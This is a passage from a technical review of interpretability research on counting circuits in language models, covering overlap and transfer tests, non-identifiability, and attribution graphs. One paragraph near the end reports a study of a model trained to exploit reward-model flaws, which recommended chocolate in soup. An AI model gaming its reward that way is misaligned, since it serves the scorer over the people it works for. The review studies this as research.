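Two circuits may share parts simply because the model needs those parts for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

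They propose that a circuit should have two properties. It should be *consistent*, meaning that the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and *specific*, meaning that the circuit matters more for its own task than for others. They took the top 10% of parts for each prompt and defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared for at least half of the prompts. If *S* is the task's circuit and *Cᵢ* is the circuit for prompt *i*, then

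consistency = average of |*S* ∩ *Cᵢ*| / |*Cᵢ*| over all prompts

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

The gap compares two drops in performance on the same task. If ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points.

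They did this twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, then with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, the results were almost opposite:

| Parts of the circuit | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Ablating another task's heads and blocks therefore did about as much damage to a task as ablating its own. Neurons were much more task-specific, but the ones that recurred across a task's prompts made up only a small part of the circuit for any one prompt. A second attribution method gave the same contrast, with a gap of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits of learned features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

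The gap for whole components is small partly because the components are large. Each circuit for Gemma-2 2B has about 24 components, nearly all MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Ablating almost every MLP block would ruin performance on any task, so the experiment can hardly reveal a difference between circuits. In the Llama model that Li and Subramani examined more closely, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were also MLP blocks.

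Li and Subramani reasonably use their results to question whether the 78% overlap reflects a shared algorithm, but their experiment is weak evidence against it. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads and left the MLP blocks working. They also showed that one group of heads affected the next as predicted, which general-purpose MLP blocks can't explain.

Addition was an exception even at the level of whole components. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the components exclusive to a circuit did not affect the corresponding task so selectively.

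A model may use the same mechanism across prompts even though the neurons involved vary, because different neurons may handle different numbers or topics within one procedure. Some neurons also recur across a task without mattering to it. Ablating the neurons common to the indirect object prompts left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani think that such recurring components, at least among the learned features in Gemma, represent the sentence template rather than the choice of name.

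### Counting mechanisms from these scores

A high faithfulness score does not show how many mechanisms a circuit contains, because a circuit with several can reproduce the model's behaviour as well as one with a single mechanism. Transfer scores, which measure how well a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another, are more informative when each circuit is faithful on its own prompts and fails on the other's. Even then, they show only that each circuit lacks something needed for the other's prompts, and the two may still share most of their computation.

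Edge overlap has to be compared with a baseline, so an overlap of 0.5 between two tasks doesn't mean that they share half their mechanism. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts of a single variant in half and found a circuit for each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48, lower than 0.58 but far above the overlap of random edges.

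The components included in a circuit can depend more on the attribution method than on the task. Li and Subramani compared circuits by their components and found an average overlap of 0.56 between different tasks when they used EAP-IG for both. Two attribution methods applied to the same task gave an overlap of only 0.23. High overlap may therefore reflect a method's tendency to select certain components, and circuits with low overlap can still perform the same task.

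None of the four tasks in Rai and colleagues involves a conflict between a memorised fact and the prompt. Grouping prompts would only partly help with such conflicts, because copying and recall can both be active on a single iPhone prompt, as the three retrieval mechanisms are in entity binding. Each prompt's edge scores would then already combine the two. A researcher could instead find a memory circuit and a copying circuit on prompts without a conflict, then test them separately and together on the iPhone prompts. If only the two circuits together reproduced the model's preference between "Google" and "Apple", both mechanisms would be contributing to it.

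## Different-looking circuits for one copying task, and models trained with two routes

Rai and colleagues found single circuits that contained more than one mechanism. Conversely, a discovery method sometimes seems to return several different-looking circuits for one mechanism, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization". They looked for it by keeping a copying task the same and changing only how common the words in the prompts were.

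### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt is a list of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. A shortened prompt might be "cloud engine paper window … cloud engine paper", with "window" as the right answer. Induction heads can do this by the same steps whether the words are common or rare.

The researchers counted how often each word occurs in the training text of the Pythia models and sorted the words into four bands, from low to very high frequency. Within a band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Each band had 703 lower-case words with the same mix of lengths, so word length couldn't explain any differences. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

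They searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, and ran the search three times for each condition, using new prompts each time. With five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of prompts right in every band. The smallest got 30–67% right, so its results are less reliable.

The circuits look specialised at first. In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average edge overlap of 0.366, and only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions. In the four larger models, the circuits for low-frequency words were also bigger than those for very common words. They also transferred better. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92% on the two higher bands, compared with 72% in the other direction.

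But circuits for the same band also differed from one search to the next:

| Pythia model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

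Changing the band lowered the overlap by only 0.013 to 0.032. A researcher who had found only one circuit per band could not have known this, and could easily have taken an overlap of 0.366 as evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Do the bands use different mechanisms?

The last two columns are the simplest evidence that they don't, because each circuit works almost as well on other words as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured this in another way. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition, and calculated

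transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain in accuracy on the condition itself

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

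It isn't clear which edges this test added. The researchers define them as edges found in only one condition, but the gains match the entire gap in accuracy between the common edges and the complete circuits. They also report that edges found in only one condition close almost none of that gap. The test therefore probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the common set, including many that other conditions share. If so, it is another measure of how well complete circuits transfer.

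The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions provide better evidence. In the four larger models, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the common edges and the complete circuits, so the other edges hardly matter for this task. Most of the other edges look like noise from the search; 87–93% of those found in only one condition appeared in just one of the three searches.

Each circuit still did slightly better on its own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage almost disappeared when the researchers ablated edges with zeros instead of values from other prompts, so they conclude it was an artefact of the original ablation. But zero ablation left the circuits in the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare, so a small real difference between bands is still possible.

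As one would expect, the components in the common edges also included all 25 heads in the largest model that had the attention pattern of an induction head. When the researchers put the target before the first five words instead of after them, the 160-million-parameter model never produced it. In 94.2% of cases it produced the word that came after the five words, as an induction head would. The model evidently does this task in only one way, by copying forwards.

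In another experiment, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a second prompt, with words from either the same band or a different one. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between same-band and cross-band pairs. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. The exchange worked best in late layers, where the last position may already hold the answer, so two different mechanisms could pass the test if they had each produced the right word by then.

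Word frequency does affect when the model's answer settles, which happened 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common ones. The cause is unknown, but the difference means the processing isn't identical in every respect, even if the same circuits work for both.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Circuits again transferred well between bands, with efficiencies of 94–99%. They did reliably better on their own band in only one of the five models, by 1.9 points. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this task, so their larger size in the copying task doesn't seem to reflect a general way of handling rare words.

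### Testing edges or whole components

Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of each component that has at least one selected edge. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, and the search selects only one of these edges. Edge-level evaluation ablates the other two, while source-level evaluation keeps them.

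In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all conditions reached about 12% accuracy in an edge-level test and 97% in a source-level test. The source-level score makes an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect because most of the missing edges start from components that the circuit already includes. In the smallest model, the two tests differed by 22 points.

Keeping extra edges doesn't always raise the score. On the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues got higher scores with edge-level ablation, which removes the extra edges, possibly because some of those edges make the model less likely to choose the right name. In the copying task, the extra edges mostly help.

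Source-level evaluation also can't distinguish two circuits that use the same components but connect them differently, because it keeps the same edges for both and gives them the same score. This matters for counting mechanisms, since copying and recall could plausibly share components.

### Models trained to copy or to remember

The copying circuits transferred between bands, but this would mean little if the same procedure couldn't detect separate mechanisms. To check that it could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two ways of finding the answer. Their experiment is also the closest controlled comparison of copying with memory.

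Each prompt starts with a cue, followed by six different tokens and then a query, which repeats one of the six. Under cue A, the model must copy the token that came after the query's earlier occurrence. Under cue B, it must ignore the list and give the query's partner in a fixed table of 512 tokens, which it memorised during training. The real tokens were arbitrary, but with words the prompt might be "lamp river stone cloud fork door river", and the table might pair "river" with "apple":

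| Cue | Source of the answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | The word after the first "river" | "stone" |
| B | The memorised table | "apple" |

The two prompts are identical apart from the cue. The researchers trained ten models, each with four layers and four attention heads per layer, on an even mixture of both. The models differed only in their random starting points, and seven of them learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy.

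Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether these seven models used different components for the two rules. They ablated all the attention heads in three of the four layers and then, separately, all the MLP blocks in the same layers. A model passed if each ablation lowered accuracy on a different rule by at least 50 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other rule by no more than 10. In one model that passed, removing the attention heads reduced copying from 100% to 0% and left the table rule at 100%, while removing the MLP blocks reduced the table rule to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six models passed, and the seventh failed because it also used attention for the memorised table.

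The researchers used the same procedure as before to find circuits in these six models, including three searches per cue. A circuit was correct when it scored the right answer above the other rule's answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Average over six models | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of a circuit | 99.9% | 57.7% |

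The transfer efficiency between rules was −0.056, so if the edges specific to copying raised accuracy by 50 points on copying prompts, they would lower it by about 3 points on table prompts. Every model met the criteria the researchers had set in advance for separate mechanisms. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct, which makes the results for common and rare words more convincing.

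The failed transfer is better evidence of this than the low overlap, because the circuits differed in size. Copying circuits had 73–91 edges and table circuits had 29–47. Circuits of 82 and 38 edges with an overlap of 0.211 would share about 21 edges, which is more than half of the smaller circuit. Much of this sharing is expected in such a small network, where circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.141 by chance. But it means two mechanisms can fail each other's tests while sharing many edges.

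On the narrow reading, these models have two circuits. The researchers selected them for passing the ablation test, and they also pass the transfer test. But the experiment lacks the conflict that makes the iPhone prompt difficult. Its cue indicates which rule to follow, and training penalised the model for following the other one. The iPhone prompt doesn't indicate whether "Google" or "Apple" is right, and the logits of both answers rise. The two-route models therefore can't show whether copying and recall remain separate when both are active.

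Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept only models with separate routes, so their study can't show how often copying and memory separate. The model that failed the check learned both rules equally well, but its routes overlapped. Overlap may be more common in pretrained models, where recalling a fact usually requires attention heads to extract the answer from the subject's position, as Geva and colleagues found. The memorised table, by contrast, needs only the token at the current position. Bayat Makou and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that their procedure would detect naturally occurring competition in a pretrained model.

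The circuits probably also lack the part that chooses between the rules. ACDC compared the original prompts with corrupted ones that had different tokens but the same cue, so an edge that carried only the cue would have had the same value in both and looked unimportant. On the inclusive reading, this part belongs to the circuit along with both routes. Finding it would require corrupted prompts with the opposite cue. Researchers could also recreate the conflict by giving the model a mixture of the two cues, then check whether each route still contributes as much to its own answer as it does alone.

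### Many valid explanations for one small network

The searches on Pythia returned different circuits for the same task, but they can't show how many valid circuits exist. Researchers can count them in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

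One common strategy for explaining a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it by assigning a logical operation to each part. Another is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. In one network trained on XOR, the first strategy found 85 different circuits that gave the right answer every time. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The second strategy found 159 valid ways of mapping an algorithm onto the same network. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network.

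A simple case shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose that one neuron computes "*a* or *b*", another computes "*a* and *b*", and a third combines them to give XOR:

| *a*, *b* | First neuron: *a* or *b* | Second neuron: *a* and *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third neuron could be computing "first and not second" or the XOR of the first two. These operations differ only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens on ordinary inputs, so no experiment on those inputs can tell them apart. A researcher could tell them apart by setting the two neurons to those values directly.

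Méloux and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability, because the accepted criteria don't identify a single explanation. They also consider whether it matters. If the purpose of an explanation is to help us predict and control the network, any explanation that helps us do this may be good enough. If understanding requires a unique explanation, researchers will need stricter criteria. Accepting any useful explanation is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't help us count mechanisms when two equally good explanations contain different numbers of them.

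Some of the 85 circuits may be versions of one mechanism. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks, reports that larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparse connections had little effect. On simpler tasks, the networks developed a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues propose something similar for Pythia.

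### Several circuits for choosing a name

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that Méloux and colleagues studied only simple networks and tasks, and report a similar problem in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for the indirect object task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 0.041. Each circuit chose the right name every time, even with everything outside it set to zero. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

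Part of this variety comes from a loose criterion, which only required the circuits to score the right name above the wrong one. With another discovery method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 under a similar criterion, but 0.34 when the circuits had to match all of GPT-2's output probabilities. Stricter criteria may therefore rule out many of the alternatives, as Méloux and colleagues suggest, although an overlap of 0.34 is still far from a unique circuit.

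A circuit can also meet the loose criterion by doing something that the full model doesn't do. Chen and colleagues found a circuit with only three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to L10H7, the copy-suppressing head that normally lowers the score of "Mary", and then to the output. The circuit leaves out the inputs that control where the head attends, so the head probably attends to all the words equally. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would then suppress "John" more, and "Mary" would get the higher score. If this explanation is right, the circuit is accurate because ablation has changed what its only attention head does.

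*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives evidence against the idea that different-looking circuits are interchangeable. Mahale searched for circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.04. The sets of sentences that the circuits got right also matched barely more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

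Many of these circuits were poor. About a third had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits chose the right name only about half the time. But kappa was also close to zero for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Mahale changed the discovery method, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept it fixed and changed the words.

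Mahale's result still raises a doubt about the copying circuits. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, which is about what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. The lowest accuracy for these models in the first table's own-condition column is 88%, and two circuits with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of examples. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 92%. There is good evidence that circuits for common and rare words differ little more than repeated circuits for the same words, but less evidence that they all compute the answer in the same way.

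If a model had completely separate circuits for a task, it should still do the task after losing one of them. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this in four models. After removing the circuit for the concept of animacy, the researchers searched the rest of each model and found no compact circuit that worked. This is evidence against a separate backup, but the removal would also have broken any alternative that shared a few essential edges with the first circuit. In GPT-2, removing one of the two name circuits that Chen and colleagues found reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though most of the other circuit's edges remained.

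Different small groups of neurons can also have the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that require two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* where the model has to think of Simba to reach the answer "Scar". For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as "Simba". This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer, he found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in a Qwen model, 7 of 10 in a Llama model and 7 of 8 in a Gemma model.

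This happened mostly when the model was unsure, in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer led by less than 4 logits but only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, but the pattern is what one would expect from his finding that the neurons' effects mostly add up. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. Any five neurons can then overturn a lead of 2, so two separate groups can each change the answer, but overturning a lead of 5 takes eleven neurons, which leaves too few for a second group. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so finding two separate groups that can each change an answer is weak evidence of two mechanisms.

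## Circuits made of learned features instead of whole heads

The number of circuits in a model depends partly on what researchers use as nodes. Most circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. But copying and recall can use the same head, as in the transformer that Li, Chen and Tong constructed. Researchers then need smaller nodes to tell the two apart.

Neurons are smaller than heads, but because of superposition a single neuron can also serve unrelated purposes, so researchers have tried to learn better units from a model's activations.

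### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations *x*, such as the output of an MLP block, as a sum of learned directions:

*x* = *b* + Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*) *vᵢ* + *ε*(*x*)

Each *vᵢ* is a direction of length 1, *fᵢ*(*x*) is how strongly it is active, *b* is a constant vector, and *ε*(*x*) is the remaining error. Training penalises total activation as well as large errors, so only a few directions are active at a time. The autoencoder has many more directions than *x* has dimensions, so it can give separate directions to things that superposition had mixed together. Researchers read the text on which a direction is active and give it a label, such as "plural nouns". They call these directions features, although a learned feature doesn't always represent a property that people would recognise.

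An autoencoder describes activations but not how the model computed them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, again using a few active features. Researchers can replace the MLP block with the transcoder and trace connections between features without interpreting the neurons in between.

### Two pathways for choosing a verb

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used learned features to explain how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", because the subject is "athlete". The nodes in their circuits were sparse autoencoder features and error terms. They estimated each node's effect with averaged gradients, as EAP-IG does for edges, and kept the nodes and edges whose effects exceeded a threshold.

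Fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's preference, while a circuit of neurons needed around 1,500 to account for half. The comparison is biased towards the learned features, because each error term is a whole vector that can carry almost any information. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also cites evidence that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of learned features.

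Marks and colleagues examined a small circuit with two pathways for sentences like the one about the athlete. In one pathway, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. The other starts with the same detection, but then features that respond to clause boundaries move the information to the end of the clause. Marks and colleagues describe this as one circuit, which seems right because the pathways share their first step and promote the same verb. But the circuit has only 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so most of the model's preference depends on parts outside it, which could include other pathways.

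Learned features can also separate computations that neurons mix together. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using examples in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, its answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. A person then read the labels of the features in its circuit and picked out those unrelated to profession. When the researchers ablated these features, the match with profession rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. When they ablated neurons instead, the match was 75.5% for profession and 73.2% for gender. A researcher who could ablate only neurons might have concluded that the two computations were inseparable.

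### A graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs, which describe how a model produces one token on one prompt. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder had 30 million features. Once it is ready, they build a graph as follows:

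1. Run the model on the prompt, and save its attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream.
2. Replace each MLP block's output with the transcoder's prediction, and add an error term equal to the difference. On this prompt, the result now matches the original model exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature, token embedding and error term contributes directly to every later feature and to the output.
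4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand, and label each group.

The saved attention weights and rescaling factors stay fixed, which makes the contributions in the third step linear. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *aₛ w*(*s* → *t*)

where *aₛ* is the activation of *s*, and *w* is the total weight of the direct routes between the two features, including routes through attention heads. The total input to *t* is the sum of its incoming edges. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 3. If a "capital" feature contributes 2 and an error term contributes 1, the total input is 6, and half of it comes from "Texas".

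Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show where their contributions come from. In one example, a user requested malware in scrambled spelling, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. On prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions, the best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model matched that model's top prediction only 50% of the time when run without error terms or fixed attention.

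A match on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the replacement works like the original model. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing groups of features in the original model.

### Parallel routes to a fact

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In its graph, one pathway runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball. These pathways resemble the relation heads and subject heads that Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found in Pythia. Suppressing the features at the start of either pathway greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had less effect on the other pathway.

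Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Direct edges also connect "Dallas" to "Austin", and these may represent a memorised shortcut.

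The researchers inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

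This is good evidence for the two-step route. Because the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, it also suggests that the shortcut can't determine the answer when the two-step route strongly favours another. But these interventions don't isolate the shortcut, because inhibiting "Dallas" weakens both routes. Lindsey and colleagues effectively treat the routes as a single circuit by comparing them to a feedforward loop in biology, where one part affects another both directly and through an intermediate.

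The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" may also come partly from the transcoder, which could be hiding intermediate steps. A cross-layer feature can contribute to every later layer, so one edge can replace a chain of steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, but the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. In the layer-by-layer version, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features also reinforced each other in a chain that the cross-layer graph didn't contain.

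The graph for the Dallas prompt also includes a late feature that is active when "Austin" is likely to come next but lowers the logit for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate confidence. The effect resembles copy suppression by head L10H7 in GPT-2, except that "Austin" isn't in the prompt.

### Approximate and exact addition

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an approximate route and an exact one. The approximate route combines a number near 36 with one near 60 and gives a sum near 92. The exact route uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and gives a sum that ends in 5. Both routes are necessary to get the answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

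The routes can be disrupted separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, they weakened the whole exact route but left the approximate route mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had combined the usual tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so this explanation is imperfect. Suppressing features for the approximate size of the numbers weakened the approximate route and did not affect the exact route.

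The routes count as separate mechanisms under the ablation test, but each contributes only part of the answer. On the inclusive reading, they form one addition circuit, just as subject heads and relation heads form one recall circuit.

The features are also active outside arithmetic questions. The feature that responds to adding 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements, and in citations where the model has to predict the year of a journal volume. In one citation, replacing this feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Small units can therefore belong to many circuits too, so two behaviours that share a learned feature don't necessarily have the same circuit.

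One group of features can support two competing answers. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as the next token, but they also provide the intermediate result that the model needs to reach the correct answer, 27. Other features represent the type of expression and help the model use the intermediate result rather than output it. The competition is between two uses of a single computation, so dividing the features into one circuit for "9" and another for "27" would put the features for 4 + 5 in both.

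### Answering or declining to answer

Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku guesses pickleball. But when a user asks which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The graph for the user's question contains features that promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active in nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names further promote declining.

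When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features. Activating the "known" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model produce words like "Hypothetical".

Other results were less clear. Activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

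The same features may contribute to false answers. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known" features were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline to answer.

Naming a sport and declining to answer are different responses, so this case resembles the iPhone prompt more than addition does. But the mechanisms aren't independent, because the features that recognise Michael Jordan promote "basketball" and also inhibit the apology through the "known" features. The dependence test therefore favours one circuit with inhibition between its parts, like the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1.

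### How the researchers count

Lindsey and colleagues don't use "circuit" in one fixed sense:

| Case | How the routes are related | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Texas | Same answer, in two steps or directly | Two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Same answer, from the name or from "sport" | Pathways |
| Addition | Different parts of one answer | Pathways, but also "separate circuits" |
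| Unfamiliar name | Different responses | A pathway and a "parallel circuit" |
| Disguised harmful request | Different responses | "Competing circuits" |

They seem more willing to count separate circuits when the routes support different responses, although addition is an exception. They also say that almost every prompt they investigated involves several parallel routes. Counting each route as a circuit would therefore give several circuits for almost all of these prompts, while the inclusive reading would give one per prompt.

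A weak route can still determine a model's answer. In another experiment, the researchers studied a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features representing the flaws contributed only weakly to this answer, and more general recipe features contributed more. Yet inhibiting the flaw features changed the answer to "vegetables". A circuit that included only the strongest route would have left these features out.

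### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An induction head can find "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph contains an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but doesn't show how the model found that word. Ameisen and colleagues say this gap makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

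Keeping attention fixed during the interventions also weakens the evidence that the pathways are independent, because the experiments couldn't detect one pathway changing where the other's heads attend. In the Michael Jordan example, features for "sport" might still influence which information the heads take from the name.

Keeping attention fixed could produce the wrong count of circuits on the iPhone prompt. L10H7 in GPT-2 attends to a copied word because earlier components have promoted it. If a researcher weakened copying but kept attention fixed, L10H7 would still attend to "Google" and lower its logit. Suppression would then appear independent of copying, as in the parallel model from the first section, even if the two are actually arranged more like the chained model.

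Later work has extended the graphs by calculating how pairs of features affect attention. According to Gao and colleagues, whose own approach is described below, this is progress but usually doesn't produce simple attention circuits, because the computation is spread over many heads.

The graphs also show only active features by default, so a mechanism doesn't appear if another completely silences it. The researchers found the inhibition of the "can't answer" features by comparing questions about known and unknown people, and a study of competition between prompt and memory would need a similar comparison.

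Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. They defend the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as evidence of how common they are. This defence is reasonable, especially when interventions in the original model support the graph, but we can't use the examples to estimate how often competing routes are separate.

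More general tests give mixed support. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The same change to the replacement model and the original had fairly similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since reimplemented the method, including for open models such as Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3 4B, so researchers outside Anthropic can run such tests.

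### Do the same features recur?

Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole components were consistent across a task's prompts but not specific to the task, and that the reverse was true of circuits of neurons. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2 2B, circuits of learned features were about as specific as neuron circuits but only slightly more consistent. Specificity was measured by how much more accuracy fell when a task's own circuit was ablated than when another task's was. The difference was 28.3% of the original accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7% for neuron circuits, and there was no difference for circuits of whole components.

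Part of the reason may be that learned features are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because different features promoted the word in different contexts. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. A mechanism could therefore stay the same while the list of features changes.

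Removing less influential nodes can make circuits look even less similar. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified graphs.

Grouping similar features would increase consistency, and the researchers do this by hand. But the number of nodes, and perhaps the number of apparent circuits, then depends on how they choose the groups.

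### Training models with fewer connections

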